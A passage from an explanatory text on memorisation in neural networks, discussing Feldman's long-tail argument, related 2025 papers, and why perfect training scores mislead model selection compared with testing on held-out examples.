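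How much memorising helps depends on the data. If few subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n, τ is negligible and memorising brings almost no benefit. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting results for language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

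### Consequences for choosing a model

A network can thus have a low risk and still depend strongly on individual training examples. Its score on those examples is then a poor estimate of its risk. For example, two interpolating networks with test errors of 5% and 10% both score 100% on their training examples.

When only one candidate memorises the training examples, it can be better or worse than the others despite its perfect score on them. In Feldman's numerical example, the memorising learner is better by seven points. With noisy labels it can be worse, just as the single-nearest-neighbour rule does worse than the five-neighbour rule. The training examples cannot distinguish these cases, because useful and harmful memorisation produce the same score on them. A validation set that a network has partly trained on has the same defect to a lesser degree, which may be why DenseNet's validation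 scores led to some wrong choices.

Stability is not a reliable way to choose between candidates, since the more stable one is the worse learner in Feldman's case. A better way is to test both on examples that neither has trained on. With 1,000 such examples, the difference between error rates of 5% and 10% is more than four standard errors, however unstable the two networks are.
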